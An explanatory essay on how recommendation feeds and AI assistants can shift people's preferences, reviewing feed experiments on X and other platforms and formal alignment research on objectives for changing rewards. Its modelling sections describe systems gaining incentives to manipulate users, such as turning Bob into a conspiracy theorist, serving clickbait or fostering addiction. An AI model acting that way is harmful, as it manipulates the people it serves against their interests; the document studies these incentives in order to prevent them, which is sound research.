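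Attitudes hardly moved on a policy scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and few of the effects were significant. In one of the minimum wage experiments, slanted recommendations left conservatives 0.03 further to the right, and moderates who had started with a conservative video 0.05 further to the right.

A null result is informative only if the experiment could have detected a realistic effect. Liu and colleagues could reliably detect effects as small as 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the experiment. For conservatives in the gun control experiment, the results were compatible with a shift of up to 0.04, equivalent to 16% of them moving one step to the right on every five-point question. The survey was sensitive enough to register other influences. Which side's video moderates saw first had an estimated effect two or three times as large as the smallest recommendation effect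 the experiments could reliably detect.

The experiments therefore rule out large average effects on these two issues from one short session, but not effects from years of viewing or large effects on a few people. If 1% of viewers moved by 0.5, the average would move by 0.005, far too little for these experiments to detect.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, did find effects in a longer experiment. In 2023 they randomly assigned American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on that feed for about seven weeks. The study ended with 4,965 participants.

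Among the 1,206 participants who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely than those who stayed to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as crime and immigration. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Across all the questions about policy and current news, their opinions moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Switching did not detectably change party allegiance or hostility between supporters of the two parties.

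Switching the algorithm off did not produce an opposite change. Algorithmic-feed users who moved to the chronological feed differed from those who stayed by only 0.02 standard deviations on the same combined measure, which was not statistically significant. Gauthier and colleagues attribute much of this asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, whose posts also appear in the chronological feed. After the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had stayed on the chronological feed. Moving someone to a chronological feed after years on an algorithmic one is therefore a poor way to approximate the algorithm's absence. This may help explain why an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram found no political effect from switching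 to a chronological feed.

Gauthier and colleagues didn't switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, so the experiment isn't a full reversal test. Users who had been on the algorithmic feed may differ from those who had picked the chronological one. The asymmetry remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and other background differences, but they can't rule out differences in personality, such as a desire for control.

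In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) used a browser extension to change the feeds of desktop users of Facebook, X and Reddit for up to six months around the 2024 American election. They randomly assigned 9,386 people to keep their platform's ordinary ranking, which served as the baseline, or to get one of five alternatives. The alternatives made changes such as promoting compassionate posts, demoting insults or adding news from reliable sources.

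On average, the alternative rankings reduced a combined measure of hostility between supporters of the two parties by 0.027 standard deviations. On a 100-point scale, the gap between how warmly people felt towards their own party and the other one shrank by about 1.5 points. That gap has grown by about 0.6 points a year in recent decades. Stray and colleagues found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. They also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even from the ranking that added news.

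Six months was probably long enough, since users typically take about three months to adjust to a ranking change. But the extension couldn't alter feeds on phones, where most people use social media, and the participants' friends mostly stayed on the ordinary ranking. Changing the feed for everyone might have a larger effect.

Duration alone doesn't explain why some experiments find effects and others don't. Stray and colleagues cite an experiment by Piccardi and colleagues in which demoting hostile political posts on X narrowed the same gap by 2.1 points in ten days. Seven weeks of switching between X's two feeds had no detectable effect on hostility between the parties. Demoting hostile posts targets that hostility directly, whereas X's algorithm also changes many other things about the feed.

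### Tastes, beliefs and habits

A taste is what someone likes when the options are equally available, a belief is what they take to be true, and a habit is what they do without deciding each time. A feed can change one of these without changing the others. The experiments on X and on the YouTube-like platform mostly measured political opinions, which mix beliefs with values. Following an account works more like a habit, because one decision keeps shaping what a person sees until they reverse it. In its summary of the X experiment, the University of St.Gallen suggests that opinions on current issues may shift faster than political identities, which may take longer than several weeks to change. None of these experiments tested whether people's tastes had changed by offering them equally available options before and after.

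The company could test whether its feed has changed viewers' beliefs, tastes or habits. To check beliefs, it could ask viewers how many documentaries they think the catalogue still contains. To distinguish taste from habit, it could ask them on Thursday to choose what to watch on Saturday evening, then compare their choices with what they actually open. Suppose viewers in the engagement group choose clips 55% of the time in advance but 85% of the time on the night, while the comparison group chooses them 55% of the time in both cases. The feed has then probably changed what viewers do when they are tired more than what they like. Telling viewers that the documentaries are still there could correct a mistaken belief, but they may still open whatever comes first out of habit.

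## Choosing an objective for a system that changes preferences

Suppose the company's experiment has shown that its engagement feed raises the preference for clips by 30 points compared with a balanced feed. The company must still choose an objective for training the next version. If it chooses viewer satisfaction because that seems better than watch time, it must also decide whether to use the viewer's preferences from week one or week twelve, since the two would give the same evening different scores. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled this choice mathematically in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They compared eight objectives and found that each one either rewards influence people may not want or is so cautious that the system can do very little.

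### A model in which the scores can change

Researchers usually describe a system that makes a series of decisions as a Markov decision process. At each step, the system takes an action, the world moves from one state to the next, and a fixed reward function scores what happened. Researchers train the system to find a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that maximizes the expected total score.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ, which determines how the person scores outcomes. Their model has five parts:

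- S, the possible states of the world;
- Θ, the cognitive states the person could be in;
- A, the actions open to the system;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that action a leads from state s and cognitive state θ to state s′ and cognitive state θ′;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step.

Because θ′ depends on a, the system can change the person who does the scoring. The cognitive state includes beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because methods that learn scores from people's behaviour can't reliably separate them.

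An engineer who treats θ as one more fact about the world and keeps a single reward function still has to decide which cognitive state to use when scoring each step. The obvious choice is to use the person's state at that step, but that is only one of the eight objectives.

To define influence, the model needs a baseline, which here is a policy of inaction. A policy influences the person if it changes how likely their cognitive state is to develop in one way or another:

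P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | policy) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, θ₂, … | inaction)

An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal under it influences the person. This is broader than the instrumental control incentive in causal influence diagrams because it includes side effects, where changing the person does not itself help the system meet the objective.

Let V(θ, π) be the expected total score of policy π when a person in cognitive state θ scores every step. A situation is normatively ambiguous if no single policy maximises V(θ, π) for every θ the person could reach. For example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to forget that and order fast food. The earlier and later Alice disagree about what the assistant should do. An assistant that learned to maximise her later satisfaction might soothe her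 worries about her health rather than encourage her to eat well, because soothing her would leave her more satisfied.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Showing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and doing nothing returns him to his original state. In his original state, Bob rates being shown the theories at −100 and being left alone at +10. As a conspiracy theorist, he rates being shown them at +100 and being left alone at −100.

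Suppose Bob starts in his original state and the system acts three times. Real-time reward scores each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Showing him the theories every time earns −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, because the original Bob scores the first showing and the changed Bob scores the other two. Doing nothing earns 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Showing the theories three times would earn −300 if the original Bob scored every step, and 300 if the changed Bob did.

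| Whose scores count | Never show | Always show | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob at each step (real-time reward) | 30 | 100 | Always show |
| Bob at the start (initial reward) | 30 | −300 | Never show |
| Bob at the end (final reward) | 30 | 300 | Always show |

The system could also mix the two actions, but no mixture does better under any of these objectives. The best policy depends on the objective, even though Bob's possible reactions are the same in every row.

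Adding the original and changed Bob's scores makes sense only if a point means the same to both. Otherwise, the total depends on how large a number each chooses. One could argue that the original Bob should give the first showing −1,000 if becoming a conspiracy theorist is so terrible for him, which would bring the real-time total down to −800. But the changed Bob could then raise his own scores to 1,000, and neither would have a reason to stop. Pettigrew's weighted average of past and future selves has the same problem.

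The same numbers fit a case that many people would judge differently. Diana is tired and scrolling on the couch, and an AI trainer can nudge her to work out. While tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100. Someone might want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone, but no formula based only on the scores and transitions can recommend both. Carroll and colleagues conclude that the right choice may depend on facts the model leaves out. They don't insist that nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want some peace.

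### Eight objectives

In the formulas below, R(θ, t) is the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. The person starts in θ₀, is in θₜ at step t, and ends in θₕ after h steps. The system maximises the expected value of each sum.

Real-time reward relies on the idea that the person living through a moment should be the one to judge it:

Σ R(θₜ, t)

Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to increase total engagement approximately optimise this objective, because a click records the user's reaction at the time. Optimising it can lead a system to convert Bob, and also to override a preference that a person holds both before and after being changed. Suppose someone initially gives 5 to inaction and 0 to influence. After being influenced, they give 25 to inaction and 20 to influence, so they prefer inaction in both states. Over three steps, however, inaction scores 15, while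 influencing them twice and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system changes them only because the changed person scores both actions higher.

Final reward uses hindsight, since people often understand what they want better after the event:

Σ R(θₕ, t)

Training a chatbot on people's ratings of finished answers resembles this objective. Earlier objections don't affect the score, so the system has even more freedom to influence people than under real-time reward. It would convert Bob even if it could act only once, because that scores 100 instead of 10.

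Initial reward seems to remove the temptation, because later preferences don't affect the total:

Σ R(θ₀, t)

One danger is lock-in. If a therapy chatbot learns Charlie's preferences while he endorses some unhealthy ways of thinking, it may keep encouraging those ways of thinking when he would otherwise have begun to question them. The objective can also push people away from the preferences it serves. In a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he hates it and scores every further step −10. The assistant keeps encouraging him, and would do so even if he scored each step −1,000, because the objective counts only scores based on his original preferences.

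Natural shifts reward avoids some lock-in by using the preferences that the person would have had without the system:

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(θ, t)

If Charlie had a 70% chance of questioning his habits by the fifth step without the chatbot, the scores that a questioning Charlie would give would get 70% of the weight at that step. This resembles the random-feed baseline in the 2022 study of simulated recommenders. But the objective doesn't reward helping someone develop better preferences than they would have developed alone. It also fails Derek, whose ambition would have lasted without the assistant.

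Constrained real-time reward forbids influence outright. The system maximises Σ R(θₜ, t), but may use only policies under which the person's cognitive state develops exactly as it would have under inaction:

P(θ₀, θ₁, … | policy) = P(θ₀, θ₁, … | inaction)

In most of the paper's examples, the only policy this rule allows is to do nothing. A feed that followed the rule couldn't show a viewer anything that changed what they enjoyed.

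Under myopic reward, the system maximizes only R(θₜ, t), the score for the current step, so it gains nothing by changing future preferences. But some influence raises the current score, and a system that can't plan is also less useful.

Privileged reward uses the scores of one chosen cognitive state, θ*, throughout:

Σ R(θ*, t)

This works if θ* is a good standard for judging outcomes. But someone has to choose θ*, and optimizing for it can still change who a person is, as Derek's assistant does if θ* represents the ambitious Derek's preferences.

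Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective, ParetoUD, themselves. The letters stand for "unambiguous desirability", which means that every version of the person considers the policy at least as good as inaction:

V(θ, π) ≥ V(θ, inaction) for every θ

Among the policies that pass, the system chooses one for which no other passing policy is at least as good for every θ and better for at least one. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but the undecided Taylor and both future Taylors agree that staying undecided is the worst outcome. The system may therefore encourage either career. In Bob's case, inaction is the only policy that passes, because the original Bob scores it above everything else.

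The table shows what each objective recommends when Bob starts in his original state, Diana is tired and Derek is ambitious. The recommendations for real-time reward assume at least three steps.

| Objective | Show Bob the theories? | Nudge Diana? | Push Derek into poetry? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Yes | Yes | No |
| Final reward | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the last step |
| Initial reward | No | No | Yes |
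| Natural shifts reward | No | No | Yes |
| Constrained real-time reward | No | No | No |
| Myopic reward | No | No | Yes |
| Privileged reward | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* | Depends on θ* |
| ParetoUD | No | No | No |

Anyone who wants Diana nudged but Bob and Derek left alone would need a privileged reward, with someone choosing θ* separately for each case.

### Comparing the objectives with the philosophical accounts

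The objectives resemble several philosophical ways of judging a changed preference. These comparisons are an interpretation, and Carroll and colleagues draw only a few of them.

Maximising initial reward is the objective closest to prior endorsement, where the company asks the viewer in week one whether they would mind ending up with a taste for clips. But scoring events is different from accepting a change in one's preferences. Callard's music student may give concerts a low score today even though she wants to come to love them, so an assistant that maximised her initial scores might never take her to one.

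Final reward corresponds to endorsement afterwards, without the safeguards that philosophers add, such as adequate reflection in Bruckner's account and knowledge of how the preference arose in Christman's. Under this objective, a viewer who is delighted with clips but has never heard that the system pushed them towards clips would count as a complete success.

Natural shifts reward is based on a principle of non-interference, which constrained real-time reward makes a strict rule. Both assume that what would happen without the system is acceptable. That is a poor assumption for people whose preferences have already adapted to deprivation. If Jayamma would have gone on accepting low wages without the system, natural shifts reward scores every step by the standards of someone who accepts them.

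A privileged reward can represent an objective standard such as Nussbaum's list or Khader's idea of basic flourishing, but only loosely, because such a standard needn't match what the person would want in any state of mind. The paper's examples of privileged reward are closer to Harsanyi's informed preferences.

ParetoUD requires agreement among all of a person's selves. Carroll and colleagues connect it to Pettigrew's test for nudges, that people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it. ParetoUD is stricter because it gives a veto to the person in every cognitive state that some policy could bring about, including states the chosen policy never produces. Suppose a viewer's feed has no documentaries, and inaction would keep it that way. If some possible feed could make the viewer loathe them, that possible self could block the return of documentaries.

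Real-time and myopic reward are versions of ordinary preference satisfaction, with whatever the person wants at the moment as the standard.

None of the objectives depends on how a change came about. If an honest argument and a trick would leave Bob in the same cognitive state, with the same scores along the way, they are rated equally good. Correcting a false belief also counts as influence. The paper acknowledges that its model can't directly express a person's preferences about being influenced, and suggests letting reward functions score the move from one cognitive state to another. The viewer could then give a high score to acquiring a taste by browsing and a low one to acquiring it from a ranking tuned for watch time, if the score also depended on what the system did.

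### How far ahead the system plans

Engineers can also keep the objective and change the planning horizon, the number of future steps the system takes into account. Some researchers recommend short horizons to prevent manipulation, while others point out that a longer horizon can remove the incentive to use clickbait.

Both can be right, depending on the number of steps, h. In Bob's case, showing the theories for h steps earns −100 + 100(h − 1) in real-time reward, and doing nothing earns 10h. With two steps the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves him alone. With three they are 100 and 30, and with ten they are 800 and 100, so it shows him the theories.

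Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases with two cognitive states, no randomness and a permanent change. If the average score per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that maximises real-time reward will make the change once its horizon is long enough. The higher average afterwards eventually outweighs any lower scores while the system is changing the person. A short horizon can also rule out some influence, because a system can't learn a ten-step plan from training episodes that last five steps.

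Clickbait works the other way round. Suppose a trusting reader gives an ordinary news item 5 and a clickbait item 8. After seeing clickbait, the reader stops trusting the feed and gives 1 to whatever it shows next. A feed that plans one day ahead chooses clickbait, because 8 is more than 5. A feed that plans two days ahead compares:

clickbait today = 8 + 1 = 9

news today, clickbait tomorrow = 5 + 8 = 13

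The system shows the news today. If it replans every morning, it will make the same comparison and keep postponing the clickbait. If the reader will leave after two days, it will show the clickbait on the second day, because there are no later days on which losing the reader's trust would matter.

A two-step horizon happens to work for both Bob and the news reader, but it would fail if readers took a week to lose trust. Any horizon long enough to include that loss would also make converting Bob worthwhile. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and the paper warns that such a change could make it worthwhile to get users addicted.

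It can also be hard to know what horizon a system has. Suppose a feed picks one video at a time, choosing whichever has the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. The prediction depends on what the feed will show afterwards. The company releases the feed, records new sessions, retrains the model on them and repeats the process. Each round improves the feed's choices given its own later behaviour, which is a standard procedure for finding the best long-term plan. If the predictions are accurate enough, the feed ends up with the policy that a system planning the entire session would choose. Real predictions are less accurate and audiences keep changing, so nobody knows how close commercial feeds come to that policy. Still, a company can't assume that its feed has a short horizon just because it ranks one item at a time.

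### Ignoring the route through preferences

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, keep the horizon unchanged and change which effects of an action count towards its score. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for it and deliberate action can easily damage it. People's preferences are an example, since designers may have no acceptable ranking of them. A share price may be another. A trading program can't avoid affecting it, but the law may forbid moving it on purpose.

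Their method requires a default action. The developer estimates how the delicate part would develop after the default, then scores every other action as if it had developed that way. Everything else responds to the action as usual:

score of action a = U(a, Z_default)

Here U is the total reward and Z_default is the path that the person's preferences would take after the default action.

The method can be tried on the earlier example of the planning feed, where the chance of a click tonight is 50% for a clip and 45% for a documentary, and seeing a clip raises the later chance for clips to 70%. With a documentary as the default, the feed has to assume that the later chance stays at 50% whatever it shows tonight:

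clip tonight = 0.50 + 0.50 = 1.00

documentary tonight = 0.45 + 0.50 = 0.95

Suppose the starting chance of a click on a clip is only 40%. The ordinary planner still showed the clip in this case, giving up a likelier click on the documentary tonight in order to change the viewer's preferences. Under the path-specific objective, the clip scores 0.40 + 0.45 = 0.85 and the documentary scores 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90, so the feed shows the documentary instead.

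With the original numbers, however, the feed still shows the clip, and the viewer's taste for clips still rises to 70%. The method removes the system's incentive to change the viewer, but the viewer still changes. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the method would be safe on the condition that the delicate part is stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. They compare it to a puzzle box that opens easily under the right pressure on the right spots but stays shut if someone fumbles with it or uses it as a mallet.

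They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, because most people can think critically and are influenced from many directions. The experiment on X's feed gives some reason to doubt this, since the ranking may have changed people's opinions without any incentive to do so. Carroll and colleagues add that the simulated recommender in the path-specific paper doesn't appear stable either. This is one reason their definition of an influence incentive includes side effects. They class the method with natural shifts reward, so it has the same problem with Derek as that objective.

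The method is also hard to apply in practice, because no experiment can measure the quantity it needs for effects that last more than one step. The company can show a viewer a clip or a documentary, but it can't show them a clip and then give them the taste they would have had after the documentary. It has to calculate the quantity from a causal model of how viewers change, so errors in that model become errors in the objective.

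### A budget for influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, take influence on preferences to be unavoidable and try to limit its size. They compare the person's expected preferences under the system with their expected preferences under a baseline policy, and call the distance between them the preference divergence. The system may use a policy only if it meets two conditions:

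sum of the divergences over all steps ≤ B

divergence at each step ≤ δ

B is an influence budget for the whole period. Kanwal and Tran describe δ as a limit on the speed of change, but the formula limits how far the person can be from the baseline at any step. Suppose the company measures divergence in percentage points of preference for clips, checks it weekly and sets δ at 10. A feed that moves viewers 10 points in the first week and keeps them there stays within the limit, while a feed that moves them one point a week exceeds it in week eleven. A speed limit would restrict how much the divergence can grow each week.

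If the company's engagement feed reached its 30-point effect by adding 2.5 points a week, its weekly divergences would add up to 195 over twelve weeks. A budget of 60 would run out in week seven. The rule would then allow no divergence, so the company would have to move viewers' tastes back to the baseline at once. A gap of 5 points for twelve weeks also uses as much of the budget as a gap of 30 points for two weeks.

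Using expected preferences can also hide polarisation. The company can't observe how an individual viewer would have developed under the baseline, so it compares group averages. If half the viewers move 30 points towards clips and the other half move 30 points away, the average divergence is zero and the feed uses none of its budget. Measuring the distance between the full distributions of preferences would detect the split.

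A budget that limits the size of preference changes can't distinguish discovery from a push, but Kanwal and Tran don't rely on it alone. They also want systems to avoid increasing factual errors in the beliefs behind people's preferences, avoid setting short-term wants against longer-term values, and keep people's options open when it is unclear what they want. They also want people to endorse the whole course of events at the end. Alone, that condition would have the same weakness as final reward, since a system could produce the endorsement by changing the person. The budget makes this harder by limiting how far the person can end up from who they would have been under the baseline.

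Kanwal and Tran criticise ParetoUD as so conservative that it would probably often recommend inaction. It is conservative because few policies other than inaction pass its test. Kanwal and Tran instead blame the fact that inaction always passes, but that alone would do no harm, because the objective prefers any passing policy that beats inaction. An influence budget is more flexible, since it allows some changes that one of a person's selves would object to. But someone has to choose B, δ, the measure of distance and the baseline, all of which Kanwal and Tran leave open. They suggest that the baseline for an educational system might be a human tutor instead of minimal intervention. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's preferences already reflect harm, as in addiction.

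### Targets other than preferences

Preferences that change may be the wrong target for a system, however carefully a designer combines or limits them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues this about assistants that help a person with many things over a long time. The paper accepts learning a reward function for a narrow task, such as buying groceries or planning a trip, where people usually know how to trade cost against quality or time against comfort. But a reward function learned from one such task gives little information about what would be good for the person across the rest of their life.

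An assistant could serve people's informed preferences, which works when preferences change because people learn. If Alice wants fast food because she has misread a nutrition label, the assistant can serve the preference she would have with the right information. This doesn't work when people change their values by choice, by drifting, or by adapting to an oppressive or addictive environment, because the later preference is then no better informed than the earlier one. Combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves brings back the question of how much weight each should get. It also treats the person as a collection of moments and ignores what makes them one person.

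Tan and colleagues propose that AI systems should follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people affected. For a general-purpose assistant, the standard would be the ideal of a good assistant. Alice's assistant would then not need to decide whether her earlier or current preference is the real one. A good human assistant would probably remind her of her earlier request, ask whether she has changed her mind, and order the food if she says yes.

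Roles could also distinguish the cases of Bob and Diana, which receive identical scores in the formal comparison. If Diana signed up with a trainer, pushing her when she is tired is part of the trainer's job, but nobody gave the other system the job of turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

The proposal helps less where people disagree about the system's role. A feed might be like a librarian, who helps readers find what they came for, or like a broadcaster, who is expected to put together an evening's programme. A librarian who steered people towards whatever kept them there longest would be doing the job badly, but a commercial broadcaster who did so might be doing it well. The company running the feed would have a strong interest in the broadcaster comparison, and viewers might not be well represented when the standards were negotiated.

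Engineers also have to be able to train a system to follow the standard. This is possible in principle. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective in their model can be rewritten as an ordinary fixed reward, provided the reward can depend on everything that has happened so far. Suppose the feed moved clips up the ranking only because evenings that began with clips ran longer. Such a reward could penalise the feed for this, even if the viewer ended up delighted, as long as the record of what had happened included the reason for each change in the ranking.

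## Designing a recommender around these tests

Besides choosing an objective, the company needs to decide which videos the feed keeps offering, which harms to rule out even if viewers seem content, what to count as approval, and what to tell viewers. The accounts of preferences and manipulation each bear on one of these decisions, and researchers have tested some of the choices.

### Keeping documentaries in view

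Elster's fox stopped wanting grapes because he couldn't reach them. Viewers who seldom open documentaries may similarly have lost interest because they were rarely offered any, which is a reason to offer them some. Besbes and Kanoria (2024) argue in *The Fault in Our Recommendations* that this can be done with little loss of engagement. They model a platform that learns users' tastes only from their choices. In their model, ranking by engagement can deprive users of much of the value they could have had, but adding riskier items that some users will love alongside popular ones barely reduces engagement.

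Placing items side by side doesn't always work, however. Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024), in *Recommendation and Temptation*, give each item an enrichment value u, which is what the user gains from it, and a temptation value v, which is its pull in the moment. The user picks whichever option has the highest score, including things to do outside the platform:

score = λu + (1 − λ)v

Here λ is the weight the user puts on enrichment when choosing. Suppose the viewer's λ is 0.25 on a tired evening, and the options have these invented values:

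| Option | Enrichment | Temptation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hour-long documentary | 8 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Ten-minute film about an instrument maker | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |
| Prank clip | 3 | 8 | 6.75 |
| Scrolling another app | 1 | 5 | 4.0 |

If the feed offers only the documentary, the viewer leaves for the other app and gains 1. If it offers only the short film, the viewer watches it and gains 6. If it offers both the short film and the prank clip, the viewer picks the clip and gains 3. One of the three researchers ordered *Lawrence of Arabia* on DVD, returned it unwatched four months later, and finally saw it on a 15-hour flight with little else to do.

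Anwar and colleagues prove that a platform with nearly complete knowledge of its users should recommend the item with the highest expected enrichment, allowing for what users might do instead. In simulations, this strategy beat ranking by clicks, ratings or enrichment alone. They also tested it on real film ratings from the MovieLens website, but had to simulate the clicks and assume that temptation doesn't affect ratings, and no real viewer has used the system.

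Taken literally, the strategy would permanently hide the prank clip, which narrows the viewer's options much as dropping the documentaries did. A milder policy would reserve part of the visible feed for documentaries, including some short ones, and keep the clips easy to find.

### A floor under the session

Sen, Nussbaum and Khader support a minimum standard that applies even when a viewer seems content. For a video feed, that could mean enough sleep and the ability to stop watching. Watch time won't show when a viewer falls below this minimum. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) demonstrates this with a model of a user who has an impulsive and a considered self.

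After each video, there is a probability q that the considered self would gain from another. Once that self has had enough, further videos bring it nothing. There is also a probability p that the video hooks the impulsive self, in which case the user goes straight on to the next one. The average session therefore contains:

wanted videos = 1/(1 − q)

unwanted videos = p/(1 − p)

Suppose each wanted video is worth 2 to the viewer, and the time spent on any video would have been worth 1 elsewhere.

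| Feed | q | p | Wanted | Unwanted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0.5 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| More gripping | 0.8 | 0.8 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| More gripping still | 0.8 | 0.9 | 5 | 9 | −4 |
| More worthwhile | 0.9 | 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 9 |

All three changes lengthen the session, so a company that measures only session length would count each as a success. But a viewer who notices that the net value has turned negative stops opening the app. Engagement can therefore rise steadily until the user suddenly quits, which Kleinberg and colleagues call going "cold turkey". The platform in their model sincerely tries to make users happy, but it fails because it assumes that users' behaviour reveals their preferences, like a party host who keeps refilling the crisps because the guests keep eating them.

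The model supports making it easier to stop rather than shortening everyone's sessions. Turning off autoplay should reduce p without taking away any video the viewer wants. Anwar and colleagues go further, arguing that when a student ought to be revising, the best recommendation may be something dull or nothing at all. The same reasoning applies to a viewer who ought to be asleep, though the viewer would have to tell the company when that is.

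### What counts as endorsement

Frankfurt's unwilling addict acts on a desire he wishes he didn't act on. To tell whether viewers are in the same position, a feed's designers need evidence of what viewers want to want, and clicks may not provide it. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) measured how far engagement and stated preferences diverged on Twitter.

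In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the engagement-based ranking selected for them. The researchers also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts each person followed, as a chronological baseline. Participants saw both sets mixed in random order. For each tweet, they reported the author's emotions and their own, and whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. Many took part more than once, for a total of 1,730 completed surveys.

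The table gives the difference between the engagement feed and the chronological feed in standard deviations. A positive number means a higher score in the engagement feed.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader wants tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

The engagement feed was also more partisan and more hostile to political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. Its tweets made readers feel worse about the other side (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). Twitter's internal tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with engagement ranking, but for political tweets, readers' stated preferences favoured a different feed.

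The gap is modest. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version with more of the raw figures, reports that 62% of political tweets in the engagement feed expressed anger, against 52% in the chronological one. Readers were also asked whether they wanted the political tweets, with "yes" scored as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. Their answers averaged 0.47 for the engagement feed and 0.52 for the chronological one, so they wanted far more of these tweets than they rejected in both.

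The researchers then built a third feed from the same tweets. They ranked each person's roughly twenty tweets by whether that person wanted more like them, broke ties at random, and kept the top ten. Compared with the engagement feed, the new feed had less anger, sadness, anxiety, partisanship and hostility, and more happiness.

The stated-preference feed was less partisan and hostile, but almost entirely because it removed tweets by the reader's political opponents and tweets that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. The feed also didn't differ significantly from the engagement feed in how it left readers feeling about either side. When the researchers broke ties in favor of tweets that were less hostile to opponents, hostile content fell sharply and readers didn't see more from their own side.

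Nobody used the stated-preference feed. It drew on a small pool of tweets, about half of which the engagement ranking had selected, and on answers that a real platform would usually have to predict. The side effect still matters for the viewer's feed, because ranking videos by the same question might remove documentaries that viewers find uncomfortable. The company should therefore set the minimum share of documentaries separately from the ranking.

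Some kinds of engagement are closer to endorsement than others. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) compared the values 715 American X users said they held with the values expressed in their feeds. The accounts people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to conflict with their values (−0.15), more so for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04).

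Likes and reposts correlated with people's stated values, at between 0.22 and 0.41. Replies barely did, at 0.06 for Republicans and −0.07 for Democrats. People often reply to disagree, yet the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. Epstein and colleagues suggest that arguing with a post may bring users more posts like it. They haven't tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement came from only 149 people. Still, a designer can reasonably treat a reply as weaker evidence of approval than a repost.

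Surveys are a more direct signal, and platforms already use them. Milli and colleagues describe a workshop where 18 experts from seven major platforms agreed that many platforms predict users' answers to questions such as "How interested are you in this post?" and use the predictions in ranking, and that this can improve user retention. Platforms still rely mainly on engagement, partly because survey answers are much scarcer than clicks. Anwar and colleagues combine the two kinds of data by assuming that people give enrichment more weight when they rate something than when they choose it. That assumption seems plausible for a considered rating, but less so for a quick thumbs-up between clips.

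Another approach, by Agarwal and colleagues, treats return visits as a sign of considered preference. This fits Kleinberg and colleagues' model, in which the considered self decides whether to open the app. But someone who opens an app forty times a day probably isn't deliberating each time.

Asking people about their meta-preferences doesn't remove the need for judgement either. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) that correcting preferences requires a standard from outside those preferences, for example to determine what counts as full information. The company can't tell from viewers' answers alone which answers to trust.

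### Explaining the feed and letting viewers steer it

On Susser and colleagues' account, the company can make its influence less manipulative by explaining it. Viewers also need some way to act on the explanation. Without one, they can steer the feed only by refusing what it offers, a problem that *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) analyses. If viewers always engage, a system that maximises watch time will keep offering whatever holds them longest. Suppose sessions that begin with clips last twice as long as those that begin with documentaries. A viewer would have to refuse clips more than half the time before documentaries produced more watch time.

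Large platforms have begun to offer a more direct method. Instagram's "Your Algorithm" summarises the topics behind a user's recommendations and lets the user change them. Arab News' *Instagram users given new algorithm controls* (2025) reports that users can also type in their own topics. Instagram launched the feature in the United States in December 2025 for Reels, its short videos, and later extended it to the Explore page and then, according to Social Media Today, to the main feed. Instagram's head, Adam Mosseri, wrote that choosing whom to follow had "quietly stopped working" as a way for people to shape what they see.

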